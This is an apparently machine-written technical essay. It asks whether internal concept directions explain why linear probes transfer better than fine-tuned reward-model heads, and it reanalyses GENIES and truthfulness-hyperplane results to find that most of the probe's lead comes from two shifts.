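# Do Internal Concept Directions Explain Why Probes Transfer Better Than Trained Output Heads?

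## Output heads, probes and the explanation to be tested

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Developers can also train the model itself to judge texts by adding a new output layer and retraining it on labelled examples. When both methods are trained on the same examples and tested on an unfamiliar kind of task, the probe is sometimes more accurate. One explanation is that the model already has a general representation of truth or quality, which the probe uses, while retraining makes the model rely on cues specific to the training examples. Whether this explanation is right in a given case affects which method to trust when nobody can check the judgments.

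### Why a judge must work beyond its training data

Reliable labels exist only for some tasks. A program can be tested, and the answer to a mathematics problem can be compared with a known answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls such tasks verifiable and contrasts them with commonsense reasoning and ethical deliberation, which can't be checked mechanically. Expert labels can also be unreliable. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that people who hold or are studying for a PhD can be wrong as often as 40% of the time on hard physics problems with objective answers.

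*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) defines "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" as tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of safety experiments implies about a new AI system. More human ratings do not help much on these tasks, because approval does not indicate correctness. One remedy the paper considers is to train on tasks that people can supervise and rely on the skill carrying over. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) applies this approach to evaluators, training one on easy problems and then using it to supervise a model on hard ones.

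A method learns from source data and is then applied to different data, called the target data. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark built from such pairs. The target data in a benchmark have labels, but in the situation that motivates this one they have none, so a developer cannot test both the probe and the output head on them and keep the better one. The developer needs a reason to expect transfer, and if the probe did read the model's own concept of truth, that would be a very good reason.

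### How a reward model scores two responses

A reward model is a language model that developers have converted to return a single number, the score, for a prompt and a response together. For example, the question "What is the capital of Australia?" might have two responses, a curt but correct "Canberra" and a full sentence that wrongly names Sydney. The reward model scores each response separately, and the higher score marks the one judged better.

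The score comes from the model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for every token at every layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the main list, the residual stream, as a running sum:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Each layer adds to the list, so the activations at layer $\ell$ equal the token's initial encoding plus the contributions of the layers up to that point. Each layer contains an MLP, a small network that transforms each token's numbers separately. The list has 2,048 entries in a small Llama model and 12,288 in GPT-3. We can think of the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and of a direction as an arrow in that space.

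The arithmetic is easier to follow in a hypothetical network with only two activations. The first rises when an answer is correct, and the second rises when it is long. In a real network's residual stream, a meaning need not correspond to a single activation. In the two-activation example, the Canberra response ends with activations $(2, -1)$ and the Sydney response with $(-2, 1)$.

The output head is the last linear layer, which turns these final activations into a score. (It has nothing to do with the attention heads inside a transformer.) It usually reads the last real token of the response:

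$$s = w^\top h + b$$

With weights $w = (0.5, 0.3)$ and $b = 0$, Canberra scores $0.5 \cdot 2 + 0.3 \cdot (-1) = 0.7$ and Sydney scores $-0.7$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard way to turn two scores into a prediction, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers it is its share of the two strengths combined. Writing the strength as $e^s$ gives

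$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The scores differ by 1.4, so the model's probability that Canberra is the better response is 0.80. Adding 10 to both scores would not change this probability. During training the developer minimises $-\log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$, which is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.22 for this pair.

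With weights $(0.1, 0.9)$ instead, the head scores Canberra $-0.7$ and Sydney $0.7$, so it now ranks Sydney higher. But if every correct answer in the training data had been long and every wrong one short, both heads would have ranked every training pair correctly, and we could not have used the labels to distinguish them. Length would then be a spurious feature, meaning a property that correlates with the label in the training data but not in general.

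### What training may change

In most reward models, the output head is trained together with the rest of the network. For example, *CRISP* (2026) adds a randomly initialised linear head to a pretrained network and trains both. Each training step changes $w$ and the earlier layers, which produce the activations that $w$ multiplies. The score of the resulting fine-tuned model therefore depends on activations that the source data helped to shape.

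Fine-tuning often uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper procedure from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices beside it. For an input $x$ the layer computes

$$z = W_0 x + BAx,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ only $r$ rows, and $r$ is small. For a square matrix of GPT-3's width, $r = 4$ leaves 98,304 numbers to train in place of about 151 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the network at first computes exactly what it did before. After that $z$ changes although $W_0$ never does. Descriptions of LoRA call the original weights "frozen", and it is easy to conclude that the activations stay put as well. They do not, though how much that matters for transfer is a separate question.

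A probe does leave the activations alone. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers, which take a reading at some layer without influencing what they measure. For a yes-or-no property the usual linear probe is a logistic regression:

$$p(\text{positive} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Apart from the $\sigma$, this is the same formula as the output head's. Training a probe changes only $w$ and $b$, whereas training an output head can also change the layers before it. A probe can also read any layer, while an output head reads only the last. The name "head" doesn't reliably distinguish the two. For example, the reward model in *OR Else* (2026) has a "head" of about a million weights on a frozen Llama network. Because only those weights are trained, this head is a probe, though not a linear one.

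### The mass-mean direction

An even simpler probe needs no optimisation. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(\text{positive} \mid h) = \sigma(\theta^\top h)$$

This $\theta$ is the mass-mean direction. (For new examples from the same data set they also correct for the way the activations vary together, using $\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the two classes. On different data they use the plain version.)

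Their case for averaging is that logistic regression can miss the truth direction. Suppose a model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. Logistic regression separates the labels by the widest margin, which tilts its direction away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature. Subtracting the average for false statements from the average for true ones avoids this tilt if the unrelated feature is equally common in both groups, because the feature then cancels out.

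But a feature cancels in the subtraction only if it is unrelated to the label. A spurious feature survives, and in the toy network, changing only the source data can reverse which answer wins. If the positive source examples average $(2, 1)$ and the negative ones $(-2, -1)$, then $\theta = (4, 2)$, and Canberra scores 6 to Sydney's $-6$. If the source answers instead differ more in length and less in correctness, with averages $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, -3)$, then $\theta = (2, 6)$, and Sydney scores 2 to Canberra's $-2$.

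AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a summary number for comparing judges across many examples. It is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If two positives score 3 and 1 and three negatives score 2, 0 and $-1$, the positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the classifier separates the classes well but has them the wrong way round, which *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) calls inverted separation. Adding a constant to every score does not change AUROC, so a probe whose cut-off point is wrong on a new task can have poor accuracy and an excellent AUROC.

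### Concepts as directions

Linear probes work only to the extent that the property lies along a direction in the model's activations. The assumption that it does is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues define a direction $\phi$ as representing a concept if the projection $\phi^\top h$ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and if adding $\phi$ to the activations shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, while a weaker version covers only some. They cite counterexamples and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation only in some settings. It does not guarantee that truth or quality is among the concepts it fits.

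A concept direction is a direction along which examples differ by the concept, whatever the task. In the toy network it is the first axis, $(1, 0)$, along which correct answers score higher than wrong ones at any length. Separating true from false in one data set is not enough to show that a direction is a concept direction. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) raises the question, for this whole line of work, of when such directions capture stable concepts and when they capture context-dependent correlations.

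Evidence for a truth direction is not yet evidence for a direction that tracks response quality. Marks and Tegmark restrict truth to declarative factual statements, such as the false statement "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They exclude compliance with instructions and correct answers to questions, so the bare reply "Canberra" has no truth value in their sense.

### Three claims in one explanation

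The existence claim is that the model itself has a direction for truth or quality that serves many tasks. If so, a researcher with labels from several tasks should be able to find one direction that ranks good examples above bad ones on all of them, and on tasks left out of the search. It would be evidence against the claim if every task needed its own direction even when all the labels were available.

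The word "holds" can be read more or less strictly. Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if it is causally relevant to behaviour. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe is trained separately from the model, so a good probe leaves open whether the model uses what the probe has found. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) warns that models can encode a property incidentally. On the stricter reading, then, if the direction exists, shifting the activations along it should also change the model's output in the matching way.

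The recovery claim presupposes the existence claim and adds that a probe trained on narrow source data finds this direction. If so, the probe should do about as well on the target as the direction fitted on many tasks, and the two should rank examples similarly. The probe's ranking should also stay accurate when length, or anything else that correlated with the label in the source data, has the opposite correlation. In the second mass-mean calculation above, the existence claim is true but the recovery claim is false, because the first axis was present but the probe learned a different direction from the source data.

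The head claim is that the other judge, a model fine-tuned on the same data, relies on source-specific cues instead. If so, its mistakes on the target should follow a pattern, such as high scores for long answers that are wrong. Changing the cue while holding quality fixed should change the score, and removing the cue from the source data should narrow the gap between the judges. Mistakes that look scattered, or that disappear with a better learning rate, point to another cause.

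Evidence for one of these claims is easy to mistake for evidence for all of them. A probe may transfer well without relying on a general concept, because the source and target tasks share a cue. For example, if correct answers are longer in both tasks, a probe that detects length will transfer. A head may fail because its training went badly, even though the network represents the concept. The probe and the head may also both follow cues, and only the probe's cue may still work on the new task. The probe would then transfer better than the head, and the claim about the head would be true, even though neither used a concept of truth.

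*No Answer Needed* (2025) concludes that the activations hold a genuine, transferable signal of the model's competence because a linear probe transfers better than a classifier that reads only an outside model's encoding of the question. This inference is risky. The comparison suggests that the activations contain something useful that the outside encoding lacks, but it does not identify it as a concept.

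Someone assessing a particular model should therefore first measure the gap between the probe and the output head on the same target data, then on other tasks, since an advantage on one target may be due to chance. The next step is to check for simpler causes, such as differences in training or in the layer each method reads. An explanation in terms of concepts is needed only if the gap remains after accounting for these. The search for a direction that works across tasks can then start with truth, where clean test statements are easy to write, and move on to response quality. Any direction found should be tested on examples where the likely spurious features point to the wrong answer. Intervening on the activations to see whether the output changes as predicted comes last, because it takes the most work and adds little if a direction has already failed the earlier checks.

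## Measuring the gap between a probe and a fine-tuned reward model

The question goes back to a 2023 experiment in which Clymer and colleagues trained reward models on one kind of task and tested them on another. They found that a simple probe transferred better on average than fine-tuning did. Their main model, LLaMA-30B, is now several generations old, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. But their results for each task show that almost all of the probe's lead came from two of the fifteen tasks.

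### The tasks and the two judges

The study has 69 distribution shifts, each a source dataset paired with a target dataset. Many are "extreme" shifts, where the target simply looks very different from the source. For example, a reward model trains on Python problems and then judges answers about US history. The others are "probing" shifts, whose targets penalise one particular wrong rule. In one of these, the better response is always shorter in the source data and always longer in the target data. Another target mentions rewards such as $100 for disobeying an instruction, but the better response still obeys it.

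ChatGPT wrote much of the data. An undergraduate checked samples from seven datasets and agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average, but with only 14 of 23 labels in a set of Reddit comments where the "better" comment is the one with more upvotes.

To make the fine-tuned model, Clymer and colleagues replaced LLaMA's last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with a randomly initialised output head. They trained the model with LoRA for 100 steps of 32 examples and kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. They took the learning rate from earlier work and did not tune it for this model size. Every method used weights rounded to four bits, which they expect to reduce accuracy by around 5%.

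Their probe is called Mass Mean Shift. It reads the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. For each attention head $k$, they compute a mass-mean direction $\theta_k$ from its outputs at the last token, with the better source responses as the positive examples. They then keep the 48 attention heads whose outputs best predict the source labels. Given two responses $A$ and $B$, with attention-head outputs $a_k(A)$ and $a_k(B)$, the probe computes

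$$\frac{1}{48}\sum_{k=1}^{48} \cos\big(a_k(A) - a_k(B),\ \theta_k\big)$$

and prefers $A$ if the result is positive. The method comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which also ranks attention heads by probe accuracy but then shifts the outputs of the best ones to make a model answer more truthfully. Nothing in the procedure looks for truth as such. If length separates the source pairs best, the procedure will select attention heads that carry length.

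### Differential elicitation

An accuracy of 60% on a new task may be good or bad, depending on how well the model could do with suitable training and how well it does with none. Clymer and colleagues adjust for both with a measure they call differential elicitation:

$$\text{DE} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

$S$ is accuracy on the target after training on the source. $T$ is the accuracy the model reaches after training on at most 650 target examples with the best method for that target, which was LoRA for 81% of targets and Mass Mean Shift for 13%. For some targets, the model was trained on a version without spurious features so that it could not raise $T$ by learning them.

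$Z$ is zero-shot accuracy, the accuracy of the original model with no training as a judge. It "chooses" the response that it finds more probable per token:

$$L(r) = \frac{1}{|r|} \sum_{t \in r} \log P(t)$$

$P(t)$ is the probability the model gives token $t$ based on the preceding text, and $|r|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The response's perplexity is $e^{-L(r)}$. For example, a response with two tokens of probability 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4. The zero-shot judge always picks the response with the lower perplexity.

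As an example, take the LoRA model trained on code and tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was right on 58.8% of the pairs, the zero-shot judge on 40.67%, and the best model trained on target data on 93.87%. So

$$\text{DE} = \frac{0.5880 - 0.4067}{0.9387} \approx 0.19.$$

Random guessing would be right half the time and score $(0.5 - 0.4067)/0.9387 \approx 0.10$, so this result is weaker than it looks. A score of zero means matching zero-shot accuracy, so guessing earns a positive score on any target where zero-shot accuracy is below 50%.

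When we compare two methods on the same target, $Z$ cancels and the difference is $(S_1 - S_2)/T$. Since $T$ is close to 1 for most targets, a difference of 0.10 corresponds to roughly ten points of accuracy.

### The headline result

From the 69 shifts the authors selected 15 for a benchmark, GENIES. They wanted a varied set, and they wanted shifts across which standard fine-tuning did not generalise well. They tested several methods besides LoRA and Mass Mean Shift:

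- Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT) also uses a difference of means, but reads the hidden states of the 16 best layers. One version uses the same prompt as Mass Mean Shift, and the other asks the model to consider how well the response follows the instruction.
- Contrast Consistent Search (CCS) uses no labels. It adds "Yes" and "No" in turn to a question about whether the response follows the instruction, and searches for a direction along which the two behave like a statement and its negation.
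- Contrastive Representation Arithmetic (CRA) combines these yes-or-no pairs with labels and averaging.
- Prompt-tuning trains a short artificial prompt and leaves the network's weights alone.
- Few-shot classification puts five source examples in the prompt and then compares perplexities as the zero-shot judge does.

| Method | DE, the 15 shifts | Accuracy with no shift | DE, extreme shifts | DE, probing shifts |
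|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 12% | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| LAT, same prompt | 9% | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| CRA | 9% | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| LAT, own prompt | 4% | 0.80 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| CCS | 4% | 0.53 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| LoRA | 4% | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Few-shot | 1% | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Zero-shot | 0% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guessing | −1% | 0.50 | −0.24 | 0.08 |
| Prompt-tuning | −1% | 0.84 | −0.06 | 0.09 |

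A method that matched $T$ on every shift would average 48%. Mass Mean Shift reached a quarter of that and LoRA a twelfth. With no shift, LoRA scored eight points higher than Mass Mean Shift. The concept explanation is meant to account for why the probe does better under a shift even though the fine-tuned model does better without one.

The probe was also better calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities were closer to how often it was right. Its calibration error was 0.30, compared with 0.37 for LoRA. Both are poor, since a judge that always outputs 50% would score 0.01 by being right about half the time.

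The CCS row is a reason to be cautious about the headline column. CCS ties with LoRA there, even though it is right only 53% of the time with no shift, barely better than chance. It can tie because the zero-shot judge is badly wrong on several of the 15 targets, and a near-random method gets a large positive score on those. LoRA gains on some targets and loses on others, and the 4% average does not distinguish this from near-random guessing.

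### Two shifts produce the lead

The next table gives differential elicitation on each of the 15 shifts, sorted by how far the probe leads. "General" means a mixture of everyday instructions and exam questions. The last column and the sums below come from adding and subtracting the paper's rounded figures and do not appear in the paper itself.

| Source → target | LoRA | Mass Mean Shift | Guessing | Probe's lead |
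|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short → long responses | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.52 | +0.63 |
| General → sycophancy mimicry | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.00 | +0.33 |
| Low-quality → high-quality responses | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.38 | +0.13 |
| Raven puzzles → US history | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| General → Raven puzzles | −0.17 | −0.08 | −0.28 | +0.09 |
| General → Spanish answers | 0.15 | 0.16 | −0.21 | +0.01 |
| General → wrong answers on request | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.36 | +0.01 |
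| US history textbook → fiction | 0.26 | 0.25 | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| General → reward seeking | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Easy → hard everyday instructions | 0.18 | 0.16 | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Easy → hard code | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.28 | −0.03 |
| General → ranking logic | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.17 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics → Reddit comments | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| General → TruthfulQA | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
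| General → survival instinct | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.10 |

The leads add up to 0.98, of which the shift from short to long responses contributes 0.63, sycophancy mimicry 0.33, and the other 13 shifts together 0.02. LoRA is ahead on eight of the fifteen shifts and the probe on seven. The average lead is 6.5 points, with a standard error of about 5, and the average drops to 2.5 points without the short-to-long shift.

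(The averages in this table are 14.5% for the probe and 8.0% for LoRA, against 12% and 4% in the headline. Rounding could move each of the per-shift averages by half a point at most, so it does not explain the mismatch. Both versions put the probe ahead by a similar margin.)

On the short-to-long shift, guessing's score of 0.52 implies that the zero-shot judge was wrong on nearly every pair, and LoRA's score of 0.00 implies that it was too. LoRA therefore transferred the wrong rule almost perfectly. The probe's 0.63 is only 0.11 above guessing, or about 60% accuracy. This is some evidence for the head claim, but it doesn't support the recovery claim, because a probe that had found a general direction for quality should have been right far more often.

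The LoRA-tuned model still preferred short answers and misgeneralised when Clymer and colleagues replaced 10% of the source examples with examples from the target, where the longer response is better. Newer reward models also have length biases, though they usually favour longer responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models chose the verbose response 60.1% of the time, and traces biases like this one to their training data. A difference of means might be less affected by such a cue than fine-tuning is, but the reason need not involve concepts.

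In the sycophancy mimicry target, the worse response repeats a mistake from the user's prompt. The zero-shot judge was right on 51.6% of these pairs and $T$ was 0.968, which puts LoRA at about 42% and the probe at about 74%. The probe's advantage is real, and its accuracy is well above chance, but the advantage depends heavily on the source data. A LoRA model trained on Raven puzzles, a kind of visual pattern test rendered as text, was right on 94.4% of the same pairs. Changing the source therefore raised LoRA's accuracy by about 52 points, compared with about 32 points from changing the method. Adding about six target examples to a source set of 650 also changed LoRA's behaviour greatly, so the fine-tuned model could evidently learn to prefer the right response from very little target data.

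The order is reversed on TruthfulQA, where LoRA was right about 64% of the time and the probe about 55%, which is close to chance. This is the target where we would most expect a truth direction to help.

### Where the probe is no better than chance

The measure $(S - 0.5)/T$ subtracts the score for guessing from a method's score, so it has no zero-shot term and zero means chance. The probe is near or below zero on six shifts: Reddit comments ($0.05$), TruthfulQA ($0.04$), survival instinct ($0.04$), reward seeking ($-0.01$), high-quality responses ($-0.16$) and wrong answers on request ($-0.44$). This agrees with the paper's statement that its best method was close to random or worse on 6 of 15 shifts. By the same cut-off, LoRA fails on five.

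The lowest of these scores come from the target where the instruction is to give a wrong answer. The probe was right on about 11% of the pairs and LoRA on about 10%. A preference for answers that are usually helpful or familiar fits the results better than a preference for true answers. A preference for true answers could explain the low scores here, since a judge that always chose the true statement would get nearly every pair wrong. But that judge should also do very well on TruthfulQA, where the probe scored barely above chance.

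### Errors shared with an untrained judge

LoRA models often transferred well, and one trained on Python problems reached 84% accuracy on US history. Clymer and colleagues argue that this does not show the models had learned to evaluate instruction-following, because the same models did poorly on the probing targets. The Python-trained model was right on only 42.4% of pairs when the instruction asked for wrong answers.

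The LoRA fine-tuned model tended to do well where the zero-shot judge, which picks the response with lower perplexity, did well. Their accuracies correlated at 0.7 across the shifts. The two judges agreed on 70% of target examples, although the fine-tuned model was right on only 66%. If their choices had been unrelated, they could not have agreed on more than 66% of examples.

This is odd, because the output head starts with random weights and so has no built-in bias toward probable text. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" would reverse whatever it learned. Differences in ability do not explain the pattern either, since $T$ was close to 1 on most targets and hardly correlated with transfer.

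Perhaps low perplexity is a spurious feature. There are many ways to get an answer wrong and few ways to get it right, so wrong answers tend to be less predictable. Choosing the lower-perplexity response was correct on 78% of source examples for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probing shifts. If fine-tuning picks up this rule, it should do so most strongly where the rule works best on the source data, but that relationship was weak ($r = 0.2$). When the models were trained on sources where the rule was usually wrong, the correlation between LoRA's accuracy and zero-shot accuracy disappeared. It should have turned negative if the spurious-feature account were right. However, this test is inconclusive, because some of these sources were so narrow that the model could have relied on repeated words instead.

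Their alternative is that fine-tuning favours features common in the pretraining data, such as helpful or agreeable personas, which happen to go with low perplexity. They consider the evidence for this weak. Later work makes it more plausible that a reward model keeps some preferences from the network it was trained from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, two families of open models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues found matching differences in the probabilities that the original language models assign to such words.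 The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings.

This complicates the claim about the head. The zero-shot judge has seen no source data, so the mistakes it shares with LoRA may come from pretraining rather than source-specific cues. In the short-to-long shift, LoRA may have failed because it learned "shorter is better", or because it favoured the same responses as the zero-shot judge, which was also wrong on almost every pair. The authors favour the length explanation, and their finding that the error was hard to correct with added target examples supports it. The score alone is consistent with either explanation.

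The zero-shot judge is far below chance on three of the 15 targets (long responses, high-quality responses and wrong answers on request), and the probe is also below chance on two of those three.

### How the authors read the result

Clymer and colleagues wrote that the direction the probe finds "often has little to do with instruction-following". Among the methods that read internal representations, those that were more accurate with no shift also transferred better. The researchers took this as a sign that these methods differ more in how well they extract a representation than in which one they extract.

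They also found that differential elicitation correlates strongly between most methods, and inferred that the methods use similar representations. If those methods include LoRA, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the probe reads a concept while the fine-tuned model reads cues. But part of the correlation comes from the measure itself, because every method's score on a target subtracts the same $Z$. In the per-shift table, the scores for CCS correlate at 0.98 with those for guessing, which uses no representation.

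Measuring accuracy from chance is a better check because it removes $Z$. Without the two shifts that produced the probe's lead, the scores of LoRA and Mass Mean Shift then correlate at about 0.96 across the other 13. The two judges did well and badly on the same targets, by similar amounts. This could be because they use the same features, or because some targets are easier for any judge. Either way, those 13 shifts show no general gap for concepts to explain. The large differences are on the other two targets, one involving length and one involving sycophancy.

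### Baselines for a new comparison

Someone who finds a gap between a probe and a fine-tuned model should first compare both with guessing on every target. If guessing is right 50% of the time, the fine-tuned model 5%, and the probe 55%, the probe leads the fine-tuned model by 50 points but is barely better than guessing. The result to explain is then the fine-tuned model's error, and a concept in the probe doesn't explain it.

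Zero-shot accuracy is worth reporting separately, rather than as part of a combined score, because it shows whether the fine-tuned model has inherited a preference that no choice of source data would remove. A simple check is to count how often the two trained judges err on the same examples as the zero-shot judge.

Results for individual shifts matter because averages can hide reversals. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), for example, a probe trained on one kind of lying separated its own examples almost perfectly but reached an AUROC of only about 0.28 on other truth datasets, so it ranked them mostly backwards. The median lead is also useful alongside the mean. In GENIES, the probe's mean lead is 8 points, but its median lead is −0.01.

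The way the targets were chosen can also produce a gap. GENIES contains shifts chosen because LoRA had already done badly on them, and it then compares LoRA with other methods on those shifts. Some of LoRA's poor results would have been due to chance, and no other method was subject to the same selection. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured a related effect by removing the test examples that were easy for one model and ranking 18 fine-tuned models on the rest. Nearly every model dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained network as the model, and none rose. Rankings also changed unpredictably with the choice of filter.

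In GENIES, the category averages in the headline table are consistent with such an effect. These averages appear to cover all the extreme and probing shifts, since averages over the curated 15 alone would be different. The two methods tie at 0.07 on the extreme shifts, and the probe leads by 0.05 on the probing shifts, less than its 0.08 lead on the selected set. To avoid this problem, a developer can choose the list of targets before training either judge, or use one base model to select difficult targets and another to run the comparison.

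Finally, detecting small differences requires large test sets. With 250 test pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about three points, and retraining with a different random seed adds more variation. Several of the leads in the per-shift table, some for the probe and some for the reward model, are smaller than three points.

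## Comparing probes with fine-tuned models on other tasks

The probe's lead in GENIES came from two of fifteen shifts, and other comparisons are mixed. Fine-tuned models tend to be more accurate when the training data are varied or the target resembles the source. The clearest successes for probes come from training on a single narrow source.

A comparison between a probe and a fine-tuned model is evidence about concepts only if both start from the same pretrained network, learn from the same examples and labels, and have training settings that suit them. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, on recognising unsafe prompts. Full fine-tuning was at first about two points ahead. With a learning rate chosen for each method on validation data, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. A two-point gap between a probe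 and a fine-tuned model could disappear in the same way.

### Training on TruthfulQA alone

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, looked for one linear boundary in a model's activations that separates correct from incorrect text across many kinds of task. They also fine-tuned the same model on the same data, so theirs is one of the better-matched comparisons.

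Liu and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat. Each example pairs a short text, such as a question with an answer, with a label for whether the answer is correct. To make the fine-tuned judge, they updated all the model's weights so that it would complete a prompt with "correct" or "wrong". This method reuses the model's own next-word output, so it doesn't add a randomly initialised output head as GENIES does.

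The probe reads attention-head outputs at the last token. Liu and colleagues first trained a small probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads and kept the heads whose probes did best on validation data. They then joined the outputs of these heads into one vector and fitted either a logistic regression or a mass-mean direction to it.

With TruthfulQA as the only source, the accuracies were:

| Judge | TruthfulQA | Eight other datasets |
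|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 82.3% | 54.4% |
| Fine-tuned model | 79.5% | 56.5% |
| Mass-mean probe | 77.1% | 50.7% |
| Original model, asked directly | 63.0% | 63.3% |

The logistic probe was best on familiar data, and the fine-tuned model was slightly better on the other datasets, which is the opposite of the pattern the concept explanation is meant to account for. Both did worse there than the original model did when Liu and colleagues simply asked it whether the answer was correct.

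The fine-tuned model's two-point lead depends on the format of the target dataset. Three of the eight datasets contain short factual questions in exactly the same format as the TruthfulQA questions. Averaging the paper's results for those three gives 64.6% for the fine-tuned model and 55.5% for the logistic probe. On the other five, which involve summaries and sentence completion, the fine-tuned model averages 51.7% and the probe 53.8%. So the fine-tuned model transferred mainly to data that looked like its source data, as the head claim predicts. But the original model was also more accurate on the three question datasets than on the other five (69.8% against 59.4%), so those three may just be easier to judge.

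Fine-tuning on TruthfulQA also seems to have reduced the model's existing ability. The fine-tuned model scored below the original on seven of the eight datasets, though by less than a point on three of them. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original model was 82% accurate and the fine-tuned one 63%. The original network evidently had information about correctness that the fine-tuned judge did not use. The logistic probe had access to the original network's activations but was right on only 51% of SciQ. It didn't recover that information either, so the recovery claim fails on this dataset.

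The mass-mean result is harder to interpret. The probe scored between 49.6% and 53.1% on all eight datasets, which could mean that its direction is useless there. The cut-off could also be in the wrong place, because the probe classifies a text as correct when $\theta^\top h \geq 0$ and has no constant to adjust. The fine-tuned model could have the same problem. It scored exactly 50.00% on CoPA, a dataset about causes and effects, as would a model that gave every example the same label. AUROC would show whether the probe or the fine-tuned model ranked the examples well. GENIES avoided this problem by comparing two responses at a time.

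### Training on 41 datasets

To broaden the training data, Liu and colleagues then collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, from sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection to arithmetic. When a dataset had no wrong answers, they usually had a GPT model write plausible wrong ones. They trained on 41 of the datasets, covering 14 tasks, and held out the same eight datasets as before, which cover the other three tasks.

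In the table below, the first column of results is for training on the 14 other tasks. The second adds the other datasets from the target's own task, and the third uses training examples from all the datasets, including the target.

| Judge | Other tasks only | Plus related datasets | Plus all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 77.7% | 76.1% | 85.2% |
| Mass-mean probe | 70.5% | 69.5% | 71.6% |
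| Logistic probe | 69.2% | 71.4% | 79.1% |
| Original model, asked directly | 64.8% | 66.1% | 68.7% |

When the methods were trained only on other tasks, the fine-tuned model beat the logistic probe on all eight targets and the mass-mean probe on six. The comparison may even favour the probes, because Liu and colleagues tuned the number of attention heads and the number of activations per head for the probes but report a single learning rate for fine-tuning.

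The mass-mean probe lost 1.2 points of accuracy when the target task was missing from the training data, compared with 7.5 for the fine-tuned model and 9.8 for the logistic probe. By that measure it transferred best, but it was still about seven points less accurate than the fine-tuned model on the unfamiliar tasks. A developer choosing a judge should care about accuracy on the target task. A small loss is also weak evidence that a judge has learned a concept, since a judge that fits the source data loosely has less accuracy to lose.

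The probes' accuracy depended far more on the variety of the training data than on the amount. Accuracy stayed about the same when Liu and colleagues cut each dataset from as many as 800 examples to 10, or about 410 in total. Training on more tasks, however, generally raised accuracy on held-out tasks.

The toy network with one activation for correctness and one for length shows why this could happen. If correct answers average $(1, 3)$ and wrong ones $(-1, -3)$, the mass-mean direction is $(2, 6)$, which depends mostly on length. Doubling the number of such examples doesn't change the direction. Suppose we add an equally large dataset in which correct answers are short, with averages $(1, -3)$ for correct answers and $(-1, 3)$ for wrong ones. The pooled averages are then $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so the direction becomes $(2, 0)$ and no longer depends on length. In real data the cues would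 rarely cancel exactly, but a cue that predicts the label in one dataset is unlikely to predict it in all 41.

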